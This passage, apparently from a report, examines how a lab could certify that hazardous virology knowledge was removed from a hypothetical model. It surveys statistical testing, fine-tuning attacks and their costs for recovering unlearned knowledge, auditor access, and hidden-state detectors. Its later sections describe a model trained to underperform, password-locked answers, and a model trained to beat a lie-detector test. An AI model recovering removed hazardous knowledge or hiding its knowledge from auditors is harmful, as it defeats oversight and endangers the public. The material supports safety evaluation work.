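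Engineers ran into similar limits when computers took over the controls of airliners. In their field, a "failure" is the unwanted event, so it corresponds to a leak. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. A 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to confirm such a rate by testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in ten billion hours. Observing one failure would take about 1.1 million years when testing one copy of the system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

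This obstacle is much smaller for a language model. A flight computer handles perhaps ten inputs a second, or hundreds of thousands in one flight. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system handled only one input a month, and a tester could run each input in a tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years would shrink to 16 days. An AI laboratory is closer to that situation, because it can question many copies of Osier-2 at once and can afford three million short answers.

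The test also depends on the "oracle", which is whatever decides if an output is correct. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster and cheaper computers had made very long tests feasible, which made doubts about the test equipment and the oracle more important. For Osier-2, the oracle would probably be another language model, like the fallible judge in Gupta and colleagues' study. If it misses half of all leaks at random, 3,000 clean results support a limit no lower than 0.2%. If it misses every leak of a particular kind, more queries won't reveal them. False alarms also create work. An oracle that raises one in every 1,000 answers would flag 3,000 harmless answers out of three million, and a virologist would have to read them all.

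Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, insisted that test inputs must be statistically representative of real use, because the same program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. An airliner's software receives inputs from pilots, sensors and the weather, and these inputs aren't chosen to make it fail. But an attacker looks for queries that make a model reveal the removed knowledge, so a representative sample of ordinary customers' questions would miss the queries that matter most.

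Littlewood and Strigini preferred Bayesian statistics, which starts with the assessor's beliefs before the test (the prior) and updates them with the results. For an assessor who starts with no useful beliefs, they derived the probability that a system which has run for a time t₀ without failure will run for a further time t:

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After any clean run, the chance of another clean run of the same length is only 50%. By the same reasoning, if Osier-2 has answered 3,000 queries without a leak, there is a 50% chance of a leak in the next 3,000. An assessor who wants to claim much more must hold strong beliefs before testing begins. In one of their examples, someone who wants to conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours must essentially have believed that before the test.

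A good track record justifies such beliefs only slowly. If a development method has succeeded on all n previous products and the assessor knows nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success on the next product at (n + 1)/(n + 2). An unlearning method that had worked on five earlier models would have about an 86% chance of working on Osier-2, assuming someone could establish that it had worked on those five.

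People have sometimes overstated Littlewood and Strigini's argument as a claim that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability below one in 10,000 or 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini denied proposing any such threshold. They said that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required, and that they would emphasize confidence more if they rewrote the paper.

### A cautious prior for Osier-2

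Few assessors could defend a complete prior, with a probability for every possible leak rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the few beliefs they can defend. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that the method considers all the priors that fit those beliefs and uses the one that leaves the least confidence after the test. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako (2025) derived worst-case probabilities that software will keep working without failure, which is close to what a regulator wants to know about leaks.

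*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025), a talk on certification, presents a hypothetical in which 90% of new, properly certified airliner models have an accident at most once in ten million flights, while the other 10% have one every hundred flights. A passenger who knows only that a model is new and certified accepts a risk of about one in 1,000 per flight, nearly all of it from the chance that the certificate is wrong.

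For Osier-2, suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the knowledge is gone and the leak rate is zero. The other 10% of her belief goes to some leak rate q that she knows nothing about. After n clean queries, the chance of at least one leak in the next m queries is

0.1 · (1 − q)^n · [1 − (1 − q)^m] / [0.9 + 0.1 · (1 − q)^n].

To be cautious, she uses the q that makes this chance largest. A high q would probably have produced a leak during the test, and a very low q will probably produce none in the next m queries either. The worst value lies in between, and for n = 3,000 and m = 10,000 it is about one leak in 6,600 queries. The table gives the worst case for the next 10,000 queries, along with the result for an assessor who starts out only 40% sure.

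| Clean queries in the test | Chance of a leak, if 90% sure at the start | Chance of a leak, if 40% sure at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 60% |
| 3,000 | 5.1% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 1.1% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.13% | 1.2% |

The starting belief matters a great deal, and 90% would be hard to defend at present. Only nine of Shone and Dunlap's 23 checkpoints did not fail their test, and even that share, about 40%, may be too high a starting belief. Enough queries will overcome a poor starting belief, but only for the kind of queries the laboratory ran.

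Regulators often like to see what Strigini calls a backup claim, a weaker claim that would hold even if the main one were false. Suppose Pellworth could show that even if the unlearning had failed, Osier-2 would leak at most once in 100,000 queries. For the assessor who started out 90% sure, this backup claim would lower the risk after 3,000 clean queries from 5.1% to 0.9%. It helps less as clean queries accumulate, because the test eventually rules out higher leak rates on its own.

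This calculation still treats the queries as independent. If the 400 questions resemble each other, one clean answer makes the next more likely, so a model that still reveals the knowledge occasionally could also produce a long clean run. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when tests may be correlated and the assessor has only weak evidence that the software is reliable, further clean results can eventually lower the assessor's conservative confidence. The laboratory would do better to spend its budget on more varied questions than on repeating the same ones.

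### Testing with a stronger attack than expected

The best reply to the unknown-attack problem is to test a model with stronger attacks than it is expected to face. Structural engineers do something similar when they design a building to hold several times its expected load, because they cannot foresee every load. For language models, Che and colleagues propose testing with model tampering, in which the tester changes the model's weights or internal activations instead of only its prompt. If tampering fails to recover the removed knowledge, prompts that nobody has thought of yet should fail too.

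Littlewood and Strigini had doubted this kind of reasoning in 1993. Software fails on particular combinations of events, and a tester usually has no single stress to increase, as he would with the load on steel. There is also no theorem that fine-tuning is stronger than every prompt. With unrestricted fine-tuning, a tester could train a model to give any answer that a prompt could elicit, but he would then be teaching it the answer. If he restricts the fine-tuning enough to rule out teaching, some prompt might elicit knowledge that the fine-tuning does not. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether fine-tuning is the stronger test in practice.

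Che and colleagues used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested eight checkpoints from each method and one public model, for a total of 65 models. They applied five prompting attacks and six tampering attacks to each model and measured how much its score rose on the biology part of WMDP. The prompting attacks stood in for attacks a certifier would not know about. Two of the tampering attacks fine-tuned the model to recover the knowledge. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of these two raised the score at least as much as the best prompting attack.

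For a harder test, the UK government's AI Security Institute contributed a prompting attack that it kept secret from the co-authors outside the institute. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. Tampering results also improved forecasts of the worst prompting attack. Forecasts based on four attacks had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual outcome when all four were prompting attacks, and 0.83 when the four could include tampering.

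The scores below are for the best checkpoint from each of four methods. Blind guessing would earn about 25%.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After the best prompting attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

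TAR resisted fine-tuning best, but its model could barely write fluent text. For every method that left the model useful, fine-tuning reversed more than 30 percentage points of the apparent forgetting. For six of the eight methods, a single training step reversed over 25 points. The study has no reference model, so there is no way to tell what the fine-tuning recovered from what it newly taught.

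Fine-tuning gave a cautious estimate of what prompting attacks could recover from most of these models, but the estimate was so high that a certifier relying on it would have rejected every usable one. Against representation rerouting, for example, the best of the five prompts gained two points, while fine-tuning gained 40. Such a model might be quite safe if Pellworth offered it through a service that did not allow fine-tuning, but a certifier using this test would still refuse it. So far, the method gives good grounds for refusing a certificate but has not given grounds for granting one to a useful model.

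The 60 out of 65 is also weaker evidence than it looks. The eight checkpoints from each method come from the same training run, and Che and colleagues do not treat their 65 models as independent. All of them derive from one base model with eight billion weights, about a quarter of the size of Osier-2. For the unknown-attack problem, the sample size is the number of new attacks, and the institute supplied one. Even if fine-tuning had beaten that attack on every model, the zero-failure formula with n = 1 would give a limit of 95%. Counting the other five prompting attacks as well would lower the limit to 39%, but only if all six had been drawn at random. The secret attack did better than fine-tuning on five models, and a certifier could not know in advance whether Osier-2 was like those five.

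The team repeated the experiment with nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompting, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation between the two methods' results.

Results carried over less well from one set of questions to another. Scores on the institute's own test of hazardous biology had a correlation of 0.64 with scores on WMDP. After allowing for that correlation, Che and colleagues found that most tampering results on WMDP predicted little about a model's score on the institute's test. A laboratory certifying Osier-2 would therefore have to repeat the tampering attacks using its own 400 questions, because a good result on WMDP would be weak evidence of how the model would do on those questions.

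## How the way a model is released changes what must be certified

Osier-2's certificate covers only customers of Pellworth's online service. If Pellworth later adds web search or publishes the weights, the weights file and its cryptographic hash stay the same, but different people can attack the model and do more to it, so the old test results are no longer enough. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI ask developers of open models to test again whenever the release mode or the model's tools change, even if its training has not.

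### From query-only access to stolen weights

A customer with query-only access can reword questions, ask them thousands of times and paste in their own text. The certificate has to cover all of this at the loosest sampling settings the provider offers. It can also take into account what the provider can do after release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI reverted to an earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025, after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Pellworth could do the same if someone found a leak.

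When a model has search tools, the customer no longer has to find the missing text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a study of data filtering, tested how much this matters with 1,000 biology questions written by a language model. Each was hard for a non-expert to answer alone but trivial with the abstract of a particular paper. Models whose developers had filtered the subject out of the training data answered well once they had the abstract. This is much easier than piecing together a working protocol from many papers, but a certificate for a model with search still has to rest on tests with search switched on.

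When customers can fine-tune a model, each ends up with different weights, and any of them can undo the removal by accident. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned several models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activations when the subject comes up, quickly stopped working, while the filtered models showed no more knowledge of biological threats than before. Deliberate attacks can be very cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a study in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, compromised a model's safety training. That attack removed refusals, which is easier than restoring missing knowledge.

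The provider of such a service has the advantage of still holding the weights. The method in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) does not survive full fine-tuning, but reapplying the same change to the weights afterwards kept WMDP scores low. A certificate could require Pellworth to do that for every customer's version and test the result.

Publishing the weights takes these remedies away. People download OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues, and OpenAI cannot recall the copies. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attacker, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to organisations with the resources of an AI developer, and note that a public release reaches all of them. A skilled team can also restore the knowledge and share the altered model with everybody, including attackers who could not have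 restored it themselves. The laboratory should therefore test against the best-equipped attacker who might share the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise says that a worst-case assessment of open weights requires malicious fine-tuning.

Inside the company, the unlearned checkpoint may be the smallest risk, because Pellworth may still have the checkpoint from before the unlearning on its servers, with all its virology knowledge. (A developer who uses removable modules might likewise have kept the module.) A dishonest employee or a thief who took the earlier checkpoint would not need to recover anything. A thief who got only the unlearned version would be in the same position as someone who downloaded published weights.

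| Mode | Attackers | Changes the certificate must cover | Claim that tests could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-only service | Any customer | Rewording, pasted text, repeated sampling, sampling settings | Within a stated number of queries, the tested attacks recover no more than they do from the reference model |
| Service with search tools | Any customer | The same, plus anything the model can look up | The same, for the model and its tools together |
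| Service with fine-tuning | Customers with their own training data, and harmless customers by accident | Every customer's altered version | For a stated training budget, the provider's checks keep altered versions below the limit |
| Published weights | Everybody, including well-funded teams that share results | Any change to the weights, plus search tools and the loss of outside filters | A recovery cost, compared with the reference model's |
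| Internal use | Staff, and intruders using their accounts | Other stored checkpoints, the removed data, internal tools | No stored version has the knowledge, or named people control those that do |
| Theft of weights | Probably a capable group, then anyone it shares with | As for published weights, plus any original checkpoint | A recovery cost, if the thief gets only the unlearned version |

A developer can move through several of these modes in turn. Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then opened wider access and an online service, and finally published the weights. A certifier could follow the same order, but good results from the online service would not justify publishing the weights.

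### What a certifier can say about published weights

Nobody can truthfully certify that knowledge has been permanently removed from published weights, because anyone with suitable texts can train the model on the subject again. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can at best make this laborious.

A certifier can state a recovery cost, but the measured cost is only an upper limit on the minimum cost. If the laboratory restores the knowledge for $500, a cleverer attacker may do it for $50. A regulator would want assurance that recovery costs at least $500 by any method, but failed attacks cannot establish that, just as they cannot rule out leaks.

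The figure becomes more useful next to a reference model's. The laboratory gives both models the same attack, continues until both reach the same score, and divides:

relative recovery cost = tokens to restore the certified model / tokens to teach the reference model

Tokens are the words and word pieces that a model reads. The ratio should be close to 1 if the knowledge is gone. A ratio well below 1 means that the model relearns the subject faster than one that never knew it, so something useful must have survived the unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) makes a similar comparison by attacking every unlearned checkpoint with the same 50 documents. It claims only to rank the checkpoints, because a stronger attack would recover more from all of them.

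### Measured recovery costs

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program searched the training documents for keywords taken from papers on biological threats. The strictest filter dropped every document with two or more of these keywords, about 8% of the total. A milder filter used a second program to restore some of the harmless documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models scored no better than chance on a version of WMDP's biology test without lettered options, and their general abilities did not suffer.

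The team then fine-tuned the models on two passes through 24,453 documents about such subjects, which took about 10,000 steps (updates of the weights) and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues describe the 10,000 steps as an attack that their models substantially resisted. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, cite the same number as the maximum needed to restore the lost performance, and estimate that one such run costs about $50. A certificate would have to make clear whether its figure comes from a failed attack or a successful one.

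Filtering does not always work this well. Casper and colleagues mention a team that found it ineffective on gpt-oss, and they suspect that the details of the filter matter.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data, so that a mostly harmless article lost only its medical passages. Medicine served as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and the models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. In the paper's best-known result, the largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing. For whole-document filtering, the factor was about 30. Both factors measure how little the models had learned, not the computing needed to teach them afterwards, which was much less than 7,000 might suggest.

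To measure recovery, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion weights, a model unlearned with RMU, a common method, needed 1.5 times fewer tokens than one trained with filtered documents and 13 times fewer than one trained with filtered tokens. It therefore needed about 0.67 or 0.08 times as many tokens as the reference model, depending on which filtered model is the reference. The unlearned model seems to fall slightly short of the first reference and far short of the second, so a certificate has to specify how the developer filtered the reference model's data.

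Maiwald and colleagues trained models that read protein sequences, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion weights, and left viral proteins out of the training data. Filtering made the largest models clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive case, at 3 billion weights, took 12 to 20 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip, and cost $47 to $79.

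That price excludes the work of finding the data, although most protein sequences are public. Even fine-tuning only on laboratory results for non-viral proteins closed 63% of the largest model's original gap on viral proteins, so a fine-tuning service that blocked viral data would not have prevented all of the recovery. The study trained each model only once, and nobody has established how dangerous a given gain in prediction is.

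In November, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added a second defence to filtering. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. After every 50 training steps, they also took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model then had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

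| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, the DETER model needed over 20 times as many tokens to learn medicine as the model made with filtering alone. DETER's training made the subject harder to learn, which a regulator who cares about cost might welcome. But a ratio this high, like RULE's very low leak rates, is a sign of suppression. It does not mean that the model knows less medicine than one that never learned it.

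Every model in the study still caught up. The 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01% of the largest DETER model's training data. By the end of the attack, that model had lost its lead over token filtering on medical exam questions. Glarou and Jaggi also trained each model only once.

The ratios don't transfer well between studies. Token filtering raised the amount of training needed to recover the knowledge about twofold over document filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, compared with almost ninefold in Rathi and Radford's, which were bigger and used a different filter. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models recover with a smaller share of their original training data, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they need a larger share. This may be because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of training data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.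 Pellworth, whose reference model is a tenth of the size of Osier-2, therefore has no reliable way to correct for the difference in size.

### From tokens to money

Suppose that Pellworth wants to publish Osier-2, and the laboratory finds that 305 million tokens, the length of the *Deep Ignorance* attack, restore its virology. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token:

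6 × 30 billion × 305 million ≈ 5.5 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Maiwald and colleagues assume that an H100 runs at 34% of its top speed and costs $4 an hour. At that speed it performs about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the attack takes about 45 hours and costs about $180. The next row of the table multiplies the number of tokens by 20, on the assumption that DETER's advantage carries over to Osier-2. The last row works backwards from the $10,000 budget in Osier-2's certificate.

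| Tokens needed to restore the knowledge | Hours on one H100 | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| 305 million | 45 | $180 |
| 6.1 billion | 910 | $3,600 |
| 16.8 billion | 2,500 | $10,000 |

To support a claim of $10,000, Osier-2 would have to withstand an attack 55 times as long as the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The attacker would have to go through the same 24,453 documents about 110 times, so he would run out of new text long before he spent the $10,000. By the same arithmetic, re-teaching medicine costs about four cents for the largest DETER model and about a fifth of a cent for the model with filtering alone.

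Computing is likely to be a small part of the attacker's bill. If he needs ten tries to find settings that work, he spends $1,800 on computing, while four weeks of an engineer's time might cost $15,000. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the bottleneck, since making the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and they think collecting good training text could cost an attacker tens of thousands. If the data costs $40,000, the total is $56,800, of which computing makes up 3%. The attacker avoids the $40,000 if somebody has already published a suitable collection.

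The quality of the text matters as well as the amount. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on text about biological threats and found which tokens it had learned the most from. Repeating the training without the most useful 10% raised the model's error on the biology questions about 21 times as much as leaving out a random 10% did. An attacker with well-chosen text could presumably manage with far fewer tokens, so the number of tokens needed to recover the knowledge means little without a description of the text.

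### When recovery gets cheaper

If the price of computing halves every two years, the attacker's ten tries would cost $450 in four years instead of $1,800, but his total cost would fall only from $56,800 to $55,450. A certifier can allow for price changes by giving the cost in tokens, operations and working hours, so that later readers can apply current prices.

Better training methods are harder to allow for, because nobody knows in advance how many tokens they will save. But they should make it cheaper to teach the reference model as well as to recover the removed knowledge. If both costs fall by half, the relative recovery cost stays the same, so it should remain valid for longer than a recovery cost stated in dollars.

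The exception is a method that exploits what the unlearning left behind. Restoring a few dozen neurons worked on some of Shone and Dunlap's checkpoints, but it can't recover a subject the model never learned. Discovering such a method could cut an unlearned model's ratio from nearly 1 to nearly 0 at once, whereas a well-filtered model has little left to exploit. If recovery takes the same measured effort for an unlearned model and a filtered one, a certifier therefore has better reason to rely on the measurement for the filtered model.

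Costs this low may not be worth certifying. None of the computing costs measured so far would stop a determined team. They might stop people without the data or the skill, but only until someone shares a restored version. The cost also matters less if attackers can get the same help more easily elsewhere. Tse and colleagues advise developers to compare a release with what is already available. If attackers can download an equally strong model with its virology knowledge intact, they have little reason to pay to restore Osier-2's.

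Since Pellworth could never recall the published copies, the certifier's margin would have to last as long as people might use them. If the price of computing halves every two years, a cost that must still be $10,000 after six years has to start at $80,000. For Osier-2, $80,000 buys about 134 billion tokens of fine-tuning, almost a quarter of the number used in the original training of the *Deep Ignorance* models.

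## The access an auditor needs

Anyone who downloads published weights can inspect them, fine-tune them and measure how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the removed knowledge. Osier-2 runs only on Pellworth's servers, so an outside laboratory can do only what Pellworth allows. Even if Pellworth published the weights, the laboratory would still lack other things it might want, such as the training data and the checkpoint from before the unlearning.

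### From questions to training records

The table lists seven kinds of access, roughly in order of how much the developer gives away. In each row, the laboratory also has the access listed in the rows above.

| Access | What the laboratory can rule out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | That the model gives hazardous answers to the wordings tried, above some rate | Knowledge that the model has but does not output |
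| Output probabilities | That the right answer still ranks above the wrong ones | Knowledge in the hidden states that does not affect the output |
| Activations and weights | That known ways of reading the hidden states find the answer | Knowledge in a form that those methods cannot read |
| Permission to fine-tune | That the attacks tried restore the knowledge within a stated budget | If an attack succeeds, whether it recovered the knowledge or taught it |
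| Checkpoint from before the removal | That the model fails only because the questions were always too hard for it | How the result compares with never having learned the subject |
| Reference model | That the model does better than one that never learned the subject, on the tests tried | Whether the reference model really never saw the material |
| Training data and logs | That listed documents went into the training | Unlisted copies, and records that the developer held back |

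Output probabilities save much work. A model's chance of producing a given sentence is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each successive word, so the laboratory can calculate a one-in-a-million chance directly instead of collecting three million answers. However, it has to repeat the calculation for every wording of the answer, and nobody can list them all. Probabilities also exposed the 14 checkpoints in Shone and Dunlap's study that had passed the standard test. But Reisizadeh and colleagues' proof applies to probabilities as well as to text, because a hidden state can contain a fact that doesn't affect the probabilities.

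An auditor can use the old checkpoint to identify which questions test the removal. Suppose Osier-2 could answer 250 of the laboratory's 400 questions before the unlearning. Its failure on the other 150 afterwards is reassuring about how dangerous it is, but isn't evidence that the unlearning worked, because it couldn't answer them before either.

Pellworth could grant these kinds of access in a different order. Letting the laboratory query a reference model would reveal few secrets and would provide the floor that Gupta and colleagues left out.

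### Reading the hidden states

Two methods published in 2026 look for leftover knowledge in a model's activations. In January, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compared activations from before and after unlearning. Their method shows both models a set of texts, some of them from the forget set. Let Y record whether a text belongs to the forget set, B the original model's activations and U the unlearned model's. The information that each model's activations contain about Y then splits into two parts:

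I(Y; B) = information only in B + shared information

I(Y; U) = information only in U + shared information

Goel and colleagues call the information found only in B "unlearned knowledge" and the information B shares with U "residual knowledge". Y carries one bit of information when half the texts come from the forget set. If B contains 0.9 bits about Y and shares 0.6 of them with U, the unlearning has removed 0.3 bits and left 0.6.

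To estimate the shared part, they train two simple classifiers to recognise forget-set texts, one from B and one from U, and penalise them for disagreeing. The more accurately the classifiers identify these texts while agreeing, the more the two models share. Simple classifiers could still pick out the forgotten texts after every major unlearning method the team tried, both on TOFU and on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter material. Models with more residual knowledge also tended to be more vulnerable to known attacks.

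The estimate is a lower bound, so a high score is good evidence that information remains. A better classifier might find information that the simple ones missed, so Goel and colleagues go too far in suggesting that a score approaching zero could serve as a certificate.

Hazardous knowledge poses a more basic problem because Y concerns where a text came from. Almost any language model can tell a virology paper from a recipe, even if it never learned virology, so a reference model might also show plenty of "residual knowledge". A similar mismatch spoiled Gulati and Wunder's test on books. The laboratory could choose a different Y, such as whether a statement about viruses is true. The definition allows this, but the experiments on TOFU and MUSE do not show how well it would work.

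Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, published in September, gets closer to the knowledge itself. It borrows the concealed-information test from criminal investigation, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Here the "suspect" is a model reading a multiple-choice question, and the reaction is its hidden state x at the last token of each option. From questions that the model answers correctly, the method computes

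w = average of (x for the right option − mean x of the wrong options).

For a new question, the test scores each option by x · w and takes the highest-scoring option as the answer that the model recognises. Ten known questions were enough to find the recognised answer 82% of the time in gemma-2-9b when the model was instructed to lie. A direction w found on one set of questions worked almost as well on others. A laboratory could therefore probably calibrate the test on general science questions that Osier-2 still answers.

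The table shows how often the test picked the right option. The last column gives this rate for questions the model did not know. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Model and treatment | Right option recognised | Questions it never knew |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models with instructions to lie | 70–87% | 28–40% |
| gemma-2-9b, trained to underperform | 85% | 30% |
| gemma-2-9b, answers locked behind a password | 93% | about 30% |
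| gemma-2-9b, circuit-broken | 90% | about 30% |
| gemma-2-9b, unlearned with RMU | 39% (85% before) | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biology, unlearned with RMU | 36% (85% before) | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biology, unlearned with NPO | 38% (85% before) | 35% |

On a third model, zephyr-7b-beta, recognition started at 91% and fell only to 46% after RMU and 51% after NPO. Unlearning also affected neighbouring subjects. When Dingeto removed only cybersecurity knowledge from gemma-2-9b, recognition in biology dropped from 91% to 68%.

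Dingeto concludes that the test separates a model that will not answer from one that cannot. That is true only if "cannot" means that no prompt, password or trigger brings the answer back while the weights stay unchanged. Che and colleagues' tampering attacks restored much of the lost WMDP score both after RMU and after representation rerouting, a form of circuit breaking. So the concealed-information test gives opposite results for two methods that an attacker with the weights can largely undo. The likely reason is that RMU pushes the activations on hazardous text towards noise, so a test that reads those activations will find nothing even if most of the knowledge is still in the weights.

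A developer can also train a model to beat the test. Dingeto did this with a model that underperforms unless it sees a trigger, adding a training penalty whenever the recognition signal appeared. The signal fell to the level found for questions the model never knew how to answer, yet the model still scored 71% with the trigger. The paper retracts an earlier claim that one version of the test could withstand this attack. The test also needs a list of candidate answers, so it doesn't work for open-ended tasks such as planning an experiment. It also can't distinguish knowledge that unlearning erased from knowledge the model never had, though that might not matter to a regulator.

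A second version of the test needs no answer key, but it does need the original checkpoint for calibration. It measures how far the recognised answer outscores the one the model gave. Given one question whose answer the trained model was concealing and one whose answer it didn't know, this version ranked the concealed one higher 72% of the time, compared with 65% for a detector that used only outputs. The figures for the password-locked model were 89% and 85%. The output detector did slightly better on the circuit-broken model, at 86% to 85%. These rates are too low to settle any single question, but they could reveal a pattern across 400 questions.

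### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues) proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how far people should trust an audit of an AI developer. The costs below are estimates that the paper describes as very uncertain.

| Level | Main access | Time and cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several checkpoints, output probabilities, safety filters switched off on request, the developer's written statements | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Already |
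| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to internals, samples of training logs and data, staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to every model, the training data, continuous monitoring | Several years; several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

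The dates for the top two levels depend on heavy investment soon. As of January, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

The levels differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, she accepts most of what the company tells her. At AAL-2, she relies mainly on evidence she has gathered, but assumes that the parts she sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving her. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs. Only an AAL-4 audit is meant to hold up against a well-resourced company that takes every opportunity to cheat.

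A removal audit is hard to place on this scale because it concerns one model and one subject, while the levels describe whole companies. AAL-1 access would be enough for the laboratory to question Osier-2, calculate the probabilities of its answers and perhaps compare them with the old checkpoint's. Reading hidden states requires at least AAL-2's partial access. Brundage and colleagues count fine-tuning among the deeper kinds of access that greater assurance is likely to require, though they don't assign it to a level. A thorough test of Osier-2 would therefore need some AAL-3 access for a few months, but not the years of monitoring.

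The required audit level depends more on the certificate's wording than on the tests. "The tested checkpoint failed these recovery attempts" is a reasonable claim for an AAL-2 audit. Ruling out that Pellworth trained Osier-2 to beat the concealed-information test would take AAL-4, because a short fine-tuning run might be enough to beat it and an AAL-3 audit should catch only major undisclosed runs. Claiming that no other copy with the virology knowledge exists would also take AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of finding the flagship model well controlled but missing a riskier version elsewhere in the company.

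Outside evaluators had much less access than this at the start of 2026. In January, according to Brundage and colleagues, most assessments relied on public information and products, and the best recent ones reached AAL-1. Some developers gave more access under individual contracts, but the terms were rarely public, and the developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Later in the year, Z.AI gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3, but evidence of removal would require more access, including to an older checkpoint or a reference model for comparison.

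### Theft, trade secrets and cost

Developers have good reasons to be reluctant to give auditors access. Model weights are valuable to thieves, and at least two frontier companies have had research-related secrets stolen. Training data and methods are trade secrets, and an auditor who works for several companies could carry ideas from one to another. Privacy law restricts who may see some datasets, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information.

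Brundage and colleagues reply that other industries already let outsiders examine confidential records under safeguards. When one company considers buying another, a "clean team" can study the records in an isolated "clean room", and its members stay out of business decisions that the information might influence. AI auditors could likewise work at the developer's offices or on monitored computers, under contracts that make them liable for leaks. The developer could show each auditor only one part of the operation. Secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a processor, could protect both the model and the test questions. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, though only on small systems outside production.

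Access can also come in stages. The laboratory might first question the model and examine its output probabilities, then ask for activations only if the model passes. A model that fails these cheaper tests needs no further examination, so this would also save money.

Osier-2's old checkpoint is the hardest to share safely, because a leak during the audit would cause the harm that the certificate is meant to prevent. Instead of receiving a copy, the laboratory could send its program to run on Pellworth's servers and get back only the recognition scores. For 400 questions with four options each, that is 1,600 numbers per checkpoint. The laboratory would then need some other assurance that Pellworth had run the program on the right weights.

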